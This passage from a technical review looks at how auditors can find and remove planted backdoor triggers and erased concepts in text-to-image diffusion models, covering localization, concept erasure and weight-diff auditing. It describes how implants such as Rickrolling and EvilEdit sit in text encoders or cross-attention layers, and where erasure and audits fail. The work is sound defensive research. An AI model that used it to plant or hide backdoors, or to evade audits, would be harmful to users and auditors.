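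The number of blocks needed varied between models and concepts. SANA concentrated its knowledge in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, famous people, places and copyrighted characters depended on fewer blocks than animals did. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing six to eight usually removed Picasso's style, but removing Van Gogh's took about twelve.

Choosing blocks by their contribution scores works nearly as well as an exhaustive search. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues tested every window of six adjacent blocks, and the best one lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767. The six blocks with the highest contributions lowered it to 0.778, with about one twenty-eighth of the work.

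In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) work at a finer scale in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained a language model to read the image model's activations partway through a run and answer questions about the final picture. To find the components responsible for the colour of a door, they run the prompts "red door" and "blue door" from the same noise, then use gradients to estimate how much each of 1,375 components moves the language model's answer from one colour to the other.

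Next, Yamamoto and colleagues swapped the outputs of the highest-scoring components between the two runs. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and swapping 32 changed it in 86%. With randomly chosen components, the rates were 8% and 13%. Some of the highest-scoring components, in the earliest blocks, were important for every attribute, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a component is specific to one concept. They tested one image model and relied on another AI model to judge the pictures.

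*ConceptAttention* (2025), another method for transformers, shows where a named concept appears in an image, but it doesn't identify the layers that control the concept.

### Could these methods find an implant?

None of these methods can find an implanted association unless the user already has a concept to test. Causal tracing requires a choice of which words to corrupt, LocoGen requires a prompt with the concept and one without it, and component attribution requires a concept to score. Trying every possible concept is impractical. Nguyen and colleagues need about 66 seconds to edit out one object, so 100 million two-word phrases would take about 200 years. Even then, the search wouldn't show which concept was implanted, because a clean model also has layers and weights that control the concept of Rick Astley.

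They could be more useful after a detector has found a trigger. The auditor could compare a prompt with and without the trigger, and score each new picture by its similarity to the picture that the trigger produced, so the auditor would not need a name for the target. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) similarly assumes that the defender already knows the trigger phrase.

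However, the methods might then identify the wrong component. LocoGen tests only the U-Net, which is unmodified in a Rickrolling model. If it gave a few cross-attention layers the vectors of the clean prompt, the boats might come back, and LocoGen would then report those unmodified layers.

Causal tracing could lead to the opposite mistake on VillanDiffusion, whose trigger word passes through a clean text encoder before it affects the LoRA. Corrupting the word would stop the implant from working, and restoring the right activations in the encoder would probably restart it, so the encoder would look responsible. IBA has no obvious word to corrupt.

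EvilEdit probably edits all 16 cross-attention layers. It changes 2.2% of the parameters, which matches the share of the U-Net that the key and value matrices in those layers take up. LocoGen, however, looks for the smallest window of layers that controls the result, rather than every layer that was edited.

A literature search found no test of causal tracing or LocoGen on an implanted association. The closest experiment is in the BackdoorDM benchmark. Lin and colleagues took models with known triggers and compared how strongly individual neurons responded to triggered and clean inputs. In a model that takes no text prompt, a few neurons responded much more strongly to the trigger at the start of generation. In a Stable Diffusion model with a DreamBooth implant, the differences were similar across neurons and grew during generation. These comparisons were visual, covered only a few layers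 and gave no success rate, so they don't show how well a proper localization method would work.

### An experiment that would settle it

A good test of LocoGen would put implants in different layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Researchers could make EvilEdit-style changes to only two adjacent cross-attention layers at a time, using layers 3 and 4 for some implants, 8 and 9 for others, and 13 and 14 for the rest. They would first check that each implant works, since edits to some layers may have no effect, then give LocoGen the trigger and count how often it found the edited pair. Random guessing among the 15 pairs of adjacent layers would be right about 7% of the time.

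If LocoGen identified layers 6 to 9 wherever the implant was, its results would show where this architecture normally controls objects and styles. Auditors would have a reason to trust it on a model with an unknown edit if the layers it identified changed with the implant's location.

The test also needs a control without an implant. For a trigger that produces Rick Astley, researchers could run the same search on the original model with a prompt that explicitly asks for Rick Astley. If they found the same layers both times, they would learn how the model draws Astley but little about the implant.

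Adding Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion models would show whether the methods can tell a backdoored text encoder from a backdoored LoRA. Causal tracing should be included in this comparison because it can search both the encoder and the U-Net. Researchers could then replace the layers each method identified with those from the original model and check whether the trigger stops working.

The experiment would take little compute. With 20 prompts per implant, LocoGen would need 300 pictures for each implant, which would take about 70 minutes at the 14 seconds per picture that the T2IShield study measured. Thirty implants would take about 35 hours on one machine.

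## Concept erasure: what it removes and what it leaves

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or person. DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit, the editing methods that Basu and colleagues built on their localization results, can both be used for this. An auditor may have to check a claim that a model can no longer draw a particular person, which is the third of the five audit questions. Erasure also looks like a natural way to disable a trigger that a detector has found. In both cases, it matters whether the edit removes the association or only blocks the usual route to it.

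### ESD: training a model to steer away

Retraining a model without the unwanted pictures takes a lot of computation and may not work. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of the training data, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. It still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from a standard set of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. These figures come from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method that needs much less computation.

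ESD starts from the distribution of images that the original model produces, p(x), and makes an image less likely the more it looks like the concept c:

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c|x)^η

Here p(c|x) is the probability that image x shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule gives p(c|x) = p(x|c)p(c)/p(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to x removes p(c), which doesn't depend on the image, and leaves

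∇log p_new(x) = ∇log p(x) − η(∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x))

A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, so the same combination works for predictions:

ε_target = ε̂(xₜ, ∅) − η(ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅))

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with the direction reversed. If one number in the original model's prediction is 0.3 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh", then with η = 1 the edited model's target is 0.1, which is 0.2 below the empty-prompt value instead of 0.2 above it.

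Training needs no pictures. The program keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains a second copy. At each step, the second copy produces a partly denoised image from the prompt "Van Gogh", and the frozen copy supplies the two predictions. The second copy then learns to output the target when it receives that prompt. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps per concept.

They also found that the effect depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and it removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him while hardly affecting other artists. ESD-u trains the other layers of the U-Net, and it also removed parts of his style from many other artists' pictures. This broader effect is a drawback when erasing a style, but it is useful for erasing nudity, which a model can produce even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

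Later tests, described below, contradict the 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

### UCE: solving for the new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, UCE, that calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers directly, without training, in less than a minute. EvilEdit edits the same matrices to plant its trigger.

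Let W₀ be one of the original matrices and W its replacement. Each concept to erase has a text vector cᵢ and a new output vᵢ, which is usually the original output for something generic. To erase a painter, for example, vᵢ could be W₀ times the vector for "art". Each concept to preserve has a text vector cⱼ and should keep its old output W₀cⱼ. UCE looks for the W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

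At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σᵢ 2(Wcᵢ − vᵢ)cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ 2(Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

Dividing by 2 and moving everything that contains W to the left gives

W(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the update:

W = (Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space. Stable Diffusion v1.4's text vectors have 768 entries and each concept adds at most one direction, so a list of fewer than 768 concepts is not enough. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also preserve every coordinate axis. *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates the UCE objective with a third term for this purpose, λ‖W − W₀‖², which penalizes any change to the matrix with weight λ.

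### When two styles overlap

To see what the update does to related concepts, suppose that text vectors have only two entries and that W₀ is the identity matrix, so each concept's original output equals its text vector. The vectors are (1, 0) for Van Gogh, (0.6, 0.8) for Monet, and (0, 1) for "art", the replacement for Van Gogh. Van Gogh and Monet have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

If UCE erases Van Gogh and preserves Monet, the two brackets in the update are (writing matrices row by row)

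[0.36, 0.48; 1.48, 0.64] and [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives W = [0, 0.75; 1, 0.25]. The table shows the outputs for this edit and two others. The edit that preserves nothing uses a very small λ because the inverse would not exist without it.

| Concept | Original output | Nothing preserved | Monet preserved | Monet and "art" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
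| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Monet | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 1.10) |
| "art" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.76) |

With nothing preserved, Monet's output loses everything it shared with Van Gogh's and becomes a stronger version of the output for "art". Preserving Monet restores his output exactly, but it changes the output for "art", which now points mostly in Van Gogh's old direction. This happens because the first entry of Monet's output must still be 0.6. The first entry of his input now maps to "art", so the new matrix has to produce the 0.6 from his second entry. This also changes the output for any unlisted concept with a large second entry.

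If the edit must preserve both, the matrix has three constraints to meet and can meet only two exactly. The resulting compromise leaves some of Van Gogh in place and removes half of what Monet shared with him. Real text vectors have far more dimensions, but related concepts still overlap. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) identifies this overlap as a source of damage to concepts the editor wanted to keep.

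The example also shows that a different input can still produce an erased output. In the edit that preserves Monet, the input (−0.33, 1.33) produces (1, 0), which is what "Van Gogh" used to produce. The edit changed which input leads to that output but didn't change the rest of the U-Net, which would respond to it as before.

UCE works well on ordinary prompts. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. On average, the rate at which an image classifier recognized the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, compared with 12.6% after ESD-u. The classifier recognized the other nine objects 79.8% of the time after UCE and 63.2% after ESD-u, compared with 78.2% in the original model.

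They also took a list of 1,000 artists and erased growing numbers of them while preserving the rest. Erasing up to 100 artists left image quality for ordinary captions about the same, but erasing 500 made the standard measure of image quality five times worse. The original matrix satisfies every requirement to preserve an artist, so those requirements don't conflict with each other, and the damage must come from the erasures.

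### ReFACT: editing the text encoder

ReFACT changes the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) designed it to update facts, for example so that "the Prince of Wales" produces images of Prince William instead of Prince Charles. It can also erase a phrase by giving it the meaning of an empty prompt.

The method edits one matrix in one feed-forward layer and treats that matrix as a store of keys and values. The key k* is the layer's internal vector for the last token of the phrase, averaged over several prompts. The value v* is a new output for that key. Arad and colleagues find it by optimisation: they adjust v* until the encoder's end-marker vector for "the Prince of Wales" is close to the one for "Prince William" and far from those for "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions. They then set

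W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the change is proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k*.

ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's parameters. In a test of 100 edits to people's roles and the appearance of things, the new fact appeared in 93% of pictures from the edited phrase and 87% of pictures from related prompts. For similar but unrelated prompts, 95% of pictures stayed correct. TIME, the cross-attention method that UCE builds on, scored 52%, 43% and 75% on the same three measures. ReFACT sometimes changes more than it should. When Arad and colleagues edited a facial feature, the person could turn into somebody else.

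Using causal tracing, Basu and colleagues found one causal location in this encoder, the first self-attention layer. But Arad and colleagues got their ReFACT results by editing feed-forward layers 7 and 9. An edit can evidently succeed at several points as the encoder processes a phrase, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stores the concept.

### Erasure in 2026

ESD and UCE are old methods, but researchers still use them as baselines, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Newer methods are much better at erasing many concepts at once. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with several methods, then counted how often a face classifier recognised those celebrities and 100 others.

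| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| ESD | 18.8% | 24.2% | 30 minutes |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2 seconds |
| RECE | 0.0% | 21.8% | 25 seconds |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 30 minutes |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 5 seconds |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4 seconds |

Sun and colleagues propose the OCE method. UCE did well with ten celebrities (2.5% and 90.9%), so its poor result here comes from the number of edits. The earlier test with 100 artists doesn't contradict this, because it measured the quality of ordinary pictures, not whether the erasures had worked.

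OCE replaces each matrix W₀ with PW₀, where P is a rotation. The rotation changes the directions of the outputs but not their lengths or the angles between them, and Sun and colleagues argue that this protects the model's general abilities. It also loses no information, because the inverse rotation restores the original outputs. OCE can therefore make a concept hard to reach by name without deleting anything from these matrices.

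*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) applies erasure to newer architectures, namely Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, which isn't a diffusion model. All three have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. The method replaces this layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer but passes the information through a small number of active features, and then switches off the features for the unwanted concept. On FLUX, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the other methods tested. Kumar and colleagues stress that users can't detach the transcoder as they could an add-on filter, but anyone who has the original public model could presumably copy its layer back.

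According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), testing with a fixed set of prompts can make an erasure look more robust than it is, because the edited model may still produce the concept in response to indirect cues or unusual combinations.

### Blocked or gone?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts the link between the prompt and the picture, so the model can still draw the concept but the usual words no longer produce it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely, whatever the input. The prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model draws something similar instead.

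One study tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painting styles in Stable Diffusion v1.4: UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent and a task-vector method. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit to cover inputs that still produce the concept. STEREO looks for such inputs, then fine-tunes the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

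With ordinary prompts, all seven seemed to succeed, and a classifier recognised the erased concept in fewer than 5% of pictures. Lu and colleagues then tried four kinds of probe:

- They searched for inputs that would bring the concept back.
- They gave the model visual context, in the form of a picture that was incomplete or partly hidden.
- They added noise during sampling, so that the model would explore more possible pictures.
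- They tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as the erasure became stronger.

The table summarises the input searches, which were the strongest probe overall. The last column gives the share of pictures of unrelated concepts that the classifier still recognised.

| Method | Did a search bring the concept back? | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | In most pictures | 75% |
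| RECE | In most pictures | 72% |
| ESD-x | In most pictures | 71% |
| ESD-u | In about a third | 70% |
| Task vector | Rarely | 60% |
| STEREO | Rarely | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | Rarely | 52% |

UCE and both versions of ESD also left the concept recoverable with visual context and with added noise, so Lu and colleagues consider them guidance-based. Gradient ascent behaved most like destruction, and as the erasure grew stronger, its outputs converged on one consistent replacement. ESD instead produced varied pictures, much like those from an empty prompt.

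None of the seven methods passed every test, and some don't fit neatly into either group. STEREO resisted the input searches, but the concept returned in about a fifth of pictures when the edited model finished an image that the original model had begun. The task-vector model could still fill in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Adding noise sometimes brought back a church from the gradient-ascent and STEREO models after the input searches had failed.

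ESD counts as avoidance because its training target applies only to the prediction for the prompt that names the concept, and not to predictions for other prompts that lead to the same picture. This is true even though its derivation starts by making pictures of the concept less likely. *AEGIS* (2026) similarly finds that erasing a single phrase doesn't remove all of a model's information about a concept.

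These probes don't measure leftover information perfectly. A strong enough search can make a model draw a subject it never saw in training, so a recovered picture could come partly from the search. A useful control would be a model trained from the start without the concept. The probe with a partly hidden picture has a related problem, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part of the object that was never hidden. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of pictures for every method, so this probe does little to distinguish the methods.

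A failed search for an erased concept is also ambiguous. The three erasure methods that best resisted the search also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so the search may have failed because the model became worse at drawing everything, rather than because it lost that concept in particular.

Even so, the main result is convincing for UCE and ESD, because several different probes brought the erased concepts back while both methods left most other abilities intact. Other researchers look inside the edited model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models with erased concepts, and *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) is about identifying which concept was erased.

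### Does erasing a trigger undo the implant?

In T2IShield, Wang and colleagues tested erasure on eight planted triggers from Rickrolling and eight from VillanDiffusion. They used UCE or ReFACT to give each trigger the meaning of an empty prompt. They then ran 100 prompts containing each trigger and measured how often the planted target still appeared. They also used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to those from the same prompts without the trigger, with 1 as the maximum.

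Before the edits, the triggers worked 97% of the time and the similarity was 0.52. ReFACT cut the success rate to 1% and raised the similarity to 0.85. UCE cut the success rate to 20% but barely changed the similarity, which was 0.53. So UCE usually stopped the target from appearing without bringing back the picture the user asked for.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are easier to represent in the text encoder, where ReFACT works, than in cross-attention, where UCE works. Their results for individual triggers don't support this well. UCE reduced the success rate to zero for all eight Rickrolling triggers, which were look-alike characters and about as meaningless as a trigger can be. It failed completely on three VillanDiffusion triggers, "mignneko" and the everyday words "coffee" and "kitty".

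The table gives averages for each implant, calculated from the individual results.

| Implant | Success after UCE | Success after ReFACT | Similarity after UCE | Similarity after ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 0% | 0% | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | 41% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.80 |

For Rickrolling, the location of the implant better explains the difference. UCE can stop the U-Net from drawing the target, but it can't recover the boats because the vectors from the backdoored text encoder no longer describe them. ReFACT edits the encoder itself, where the original words are still available.

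UCE's failures on VillanDiffusion are harder to explain, because the text encoder is clean and the vectors for the other words should still be usable. For the three triggers on which UCE failed, the similarity barely changed after the edit. Wang and colleagues don't say why. Their test also can't separate the effect of the kind of trigger from the effect of the implant's location, since all the look-alike characters were in one implant and all the words in the other. Planting the same triggers in both places would separate the two.

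ReFACT's success on VillanDiffusion is also only partial, because it disables the trigger but probably leaves the planted association in place. The association is in the LoRA, which ReFACT doesn't edit. ReFACT changes the text encoder so that the trigger word no longer produces the vector the LoRA responds to. Attaching the same LoRA to a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion should therefore make the trigger work again. Removing the meaning of "coffee" may also leave the model unable to draw coffee, and neither of the two measures would detect this.

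ESD-style erasure did poorly in a separate test on BadT2I. In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) planted one trigger that adds a patch to the picture and another that turns it black and white. They treated each trigger as a concept and steered the model away from it. This gave clean pictures for 20% of prompts with the patch trigger and 59% of prompts with the black-and-white trigger.

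Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues had more success training the backdoored model to make the same noise prediction for a triggered prompt as it makes for the clean version of that prompt. The model still works normally without the trigger, so its predictions for clean prompts can serve as the training target. This training alone gave clean pictures 97% of the time for the patch and 90% for the style. Matching the cross-attention maps as well raised the best results to 100% and 93%, although these came from two different versions of the method.

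A plausible reason for the difference is that steering away from a trigger only gives the model something to avoid, while the clean prompt gives it the correct target. That target is available only to someone who already knows at least part of the trigger, since they have to write both versions of the prompt.

In *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2026, first posted in 2025), Braun, Grebe and colleagues found that erasing a target concept does not always remove a planted link to it.

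Concept erasure therefore can't replace a search for implants, because every method here, like causal tracing and LocoGen, has to be given a name to start from. Erasing every suspicious word in advance isn't practical either, since a few hundred edits can ruin a model's pictures.

Clean pictures after an erasure are also limited evidence. If a trigger still worked 3% of the time, 100 test prompts would all come out clean about 5% of the time. More prompts would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't rule out a different input that leads to the same picture, or an implant in a component the edit didn't touch. An auditor who has the original model can check the second possibility by restoring its components one at a time and rerunning the trigger. If the planted picture returns, the edit had blocked the route to it without removing it.

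## Identifying what a model was changed to add or remove

Besides restoring components from the original model one at a time, an auditor can compare the two versions directly. This may reveal what somebody added or removed before anyone has typed a triggered prompt. The difficulty depends on how much the auditor already suspects. An auditor checking a named concept might test whether an uploaded model has learned to draw a particular actress. An auditor choosing from a list might work out which of 1,000 names somebody added or removed. In blind discovery, the auditor has neither a name nor a list.

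PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing), a 2025 method, checks a model for a named concept. It was designed for platforms such as Civitai, where people share fine-tuned image models. In about 15 minutes, someone with a home computer and 20 pictures of a person can train a LoRA to generate images of that person. In 2025, researchers counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, 96% of which targeted women.

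Typing the person's name into such a model may be inconclusive, because the LoRA may respond to some other word. PAIA's developers collected the descriptions of 100,200 LoRAs on Civitai, and most listed no trigger word. Some of the rest used made-up words such as "ohwx".

### Comparing errors with the base model

PAIA needs the weights of the fine-tuned model and its base, plus about ten pictures of the concept. It adds known noise ε to a picture, runs both models on the result, and compares how well they predict the noise:

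calibrated error = ‖ε̂_new(xₜ, c) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂_base(xₜ, c) − ε‖²

A model fine-tuned on pictures of an actress should have a lower error than its base on a new picture of her, so the calibrated error should be negative. If the base model's error is 0.10 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.07, the calibrated error is −0.03. On an unrelated picture, the fine-tuned model might do slightly worse than the base, with an error of 0.11 compared to 0.10, and the calibrated error would be +0.01.

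The auditor doesn't know which prompt c the model's maker used, so an image-captioning program writes one from the picture. A poor caption could make the comparison unreliable, but it matters less in the late denoising steps, when the picture has mostly formed.

PAIA's developers explain this with the attention weights. If S lists the weights at one image location, part of the layer's sensitivity to the prompt depends on

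diag(S) − SSᵀ

where diag(S) is a matrix with the weights along its diagonal. With two tokens that each have a weight of 0.5, the diagonal entries are 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, they are only 0.0099. In the developers' measurements, attention settles on the start marker in the late steps, so this part of the sensitivity shrinks towards zero.

The prompt can't change the start marker's value vector, because CLIP passes information only forwards and nothing comes before the start marker. A location that draws almost entirely on the start marker therefore gets almost the same input whatever the caption contains.

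Late steps have a drawback, though. They mostly settle texture and detail, while the early steps decide what is in the picture, and the early errors separate learned concepts from unlearned ones better. PAIA therefore uses both halves of the run but treats them differently. Its conditional calibrated error is

- in the late half, ‖ε̂_new − ε‖² − ‖ε̂_base − ε‖², as before
- in the early half, ‖ε̂_hybrid − ε‖² − ‖ε̂_base − ε‖²

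The hybrid has the base model's cross-attention layers and the fine-tuned model's weights everywhere else. This keeps most of what the model has learned while reducing the influence of the caption.

To decide whether the model has learned the concept, PAIA computes the same errors for 100 pictures of other concepts and trains an isolation forest on them. An isolation forest splits data at random many times and treats a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. If the errors for the actress's pictures are unusual, the answer is yes. The auditor needs no labelled examples of models that have learned the concept.

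### What PAIA found

PAIA's developers tested it on 320 models they had fine-tuned themselves, with LoRAs for celebrities or cartoon characters. The table gives the accuracy on models trained on one concept each. The other methods first find a prompt, using either a captioning program or one of two search algorithms (UnlearnDiff and PEZ), then generate pictures and have a classifier or CLIP judge them.

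| Method | Celebrities | Cartoons | Time per celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, classifier | 53% | 79% | 75 seconds |
| Caption, CLIP | 57% | 63% | 76 seconds |
| UnlearnDiff, classifier | 58% | 60% | 2,010 seconds |
| UnlearnDiff, CLIP | 51% | 44% | 1,560 seconds |
| PEZ, classifier | 75% | 77% | 1,162 seconds |
| PEZ, CLIP | 59% | 55% | 933 seconds |
| PAIA | 92% | 92% | 54 or 483 seconds |

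The developers report that PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods. They base this on the 54-second figure, which leaves out the time needed to process the pictures of other concepts. An auditor does this processing once per model, so the figure is fair for someone who checks many concepts. For a single concept, PAIA takes 483 seconds, which is two to four times faster than the prompt searches but slower than captioning.

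With the classifier, UnlearnDiff found 92% of the celebrities, but only 55% of its detections were correct. One likely reason is that Stable Diffusion can already draw many famous people, and a strong search finds the prompt that makes it do so. PAIA tests only whether fine-tuning made the model better at drawing the concept, so a negative result doesn't mean the model can't draw the person.

In one experiment, which comes close to planting an association, the developers trained 50 celebrity models and 10 cartoon models with trigger words unrelated to the pictures. PAIA found the concept in all of them without receiving the trigger word, and its overall accuracy was 94% for celebrities and 92% for cartoons. The two captioning methods did about 20 percentage points better on these celebrity models than on the ordinary ones. The developers suggest that models memorise odd trigger words more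 strongly, which supports Casper and colleagues' worry that planted associations are easier to find than ordinary ones.

PAIA would probably miss some of the five implants from the detection experiments. Rickrolling leaves the U-Net unchanged, so without the trigger character both versions should predict nearly the same noise, and the calibrated error would be close to zero. EvilEdit changes only the cross-attention layers, which PAIA replaces with the originals for half of the run. EvilEdit's target also appears only with the trigger phrase.

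The developers also tested 771 community models from Civitai, again with an accuracy above 90%. In a version of the study with 690 models, accuracy by category ranged from 92.7% for films to 96.9% for cartoons. Many mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film or works by the same creator. The models were popular LoRAs for Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the developers tested them one at a time, although users often load several together. The developers assume that nobody has deliberately trained the model to evade the audit.

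### One model, 1,000 concepts

The right answer was yes in half of the cases in these tests. The published accuracy and recall imply a false-alarm rate of 3% to 8% in the Civitai categories, and of 10% for celebrities and 16% for cartoons in the table above.

Suppose someone trained a model on one cartoon character, and an auditor who doesn't know which one checks 1,000 characters in turn. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the 999 wrong characters produce about 50 false alarms. Even if PAIA flags the right character 95% of the time, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁹⁹⁹, which is practically zero. For a 50% chance of no false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.07%.

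The audit would also take about 15 hours at 54 seconds per concept, and somebody would have to collect 10,000 pictures.

PAIA's errors probably aren't independent, since many involve related concepts. Several of the 50 false alarms might be characters from the same film as the real one, which would show the auditor where to look. But repeating the test with new pictures would remove fewer false alarms than if the errors were independent.

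The auditor could instead rank the characters by score and look at the top of the list. This requires a much more accurate score than checking one character does. An AUC of 98% would be excellent for a yes-or-no test, but in a ranking it means that 2% of the wrong characters, or about 20, place above the right one on average. The AUC has to exceed 99.9% to bring that average below one.

### Which concept did somebody erase?

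*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* presents TRACER, which uses a model's weights from before and after an erasure to pick out the erased concepts from a list that must contain the right answers. The standard list has 1,000 object names from ImageNet, and a longer one adds an English dictionary for a total of 73,406 entries. TRACER works without information about the erasure method or the number of erased concepts, and it generates no pictures.

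It begins by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones. If the difference for one matrix is ΔW and a concept has the text vector x, the edit changes the matrix's output for that concept by ΔWx. The squared length of this change is

‖ΔWx‖² = xᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)x

An editor who erases Van Gogh has to change the output for "Van Gogh" and tries to leave other outputs alone, so a large change in a concept's output is a clue that the concept was edited. In the two-dimensional UCE example that erased Van Gogh and preserved Monet, the original matrix was the identity and the edited one was [0, 0.75; 1, 0.25], so ΔW = [−1, 0.75; 1, −0.75].

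| Concept | Text vector x | Change ΔWx | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Monet | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "art" | (0, 1) | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.13 |

Van Gogh scores highest, but "art" also gets a substantial score. Nobody meant to erase "art"; its output changed as a side effect of preserving Monet. With thousands of candidates, such side effects could easily push a wrong word to the top, so TRACER refines the scores in several ways.

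The method combines evidence from all the edited matrices and can reduce the influence of the most heavily edited ones so they don't dominate. It can also shrink the directions that most text vectors share, because words with large components along those directions would otherwise score well for almost any edit.

TRACER then picks the concepts one at a time. After choosing the best candidate, it scores the others by how much of the remaining change they explain. If it has already chosen "church", "chapel" should add little because its vector is similar, but a second erased concept such as "parachute" should add a lot. TRACER also skips entries whose words overlap completely with a chosen one, so "bus" rules out "school bus".

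To decide when to stop, it measures how far the leading candidate stands out from the rest:

confidence = (highest score − median) / (75th percentile − median)

Suppose the median score is 1 and the 75th percentile is 2. A top candidate that scores 9 has a confidence of 8. If the best remaining candidate after a few picks scores only 3, the confidence has dropped to 2, which suggests that TRACER has found all the erased concepts. TRACER normally estimates the number of erased concepts by counting the picks before the sharpest drop in confidence. If the confidence rises at first, it uses the first large drop instead.

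Some erasure methods change layers that receive a mixture of text and image information, so a text vector alone isn't enough. For those layers, TRACER runs each candidate's prompt through the network with a fixed noisy image and records the edited matrix's input.

TRACER also chooses its own settings by trying 24 combinations and keeping the one that gives the highest confidence before the first pick. Unlike tuning SET, this needs no labelled examples. When the researchers fixed the settings in advance, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 100% to between 78% and 92%, depending on the erasure method.

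### How often TRACER was right

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it included every erased concept and nothing else. The table shows results for seven of the twelve erasure methods they tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5, each at the largest number of erased concepts they tried. TRACER was right every time on the other five.

| Erasure method | Objects erased | Exactly right | Styles erased | Exactly right |
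|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 5 | 94% | 10 | 92% |
| UCE | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| MACE | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| ConceptPrune | 10 | 94% | 10 | 100% |
| SPEED | 3 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| STEREO | 3 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

TRACER also worked on two diffusion transformers. It was right every time on FLUX.1, and on Stable Diffusion 3 it made errors only after UCE had erased five objects, where it scored 94%. Its lowest score was 90%, on a video model after a method called VideoEraser had removed three objects.

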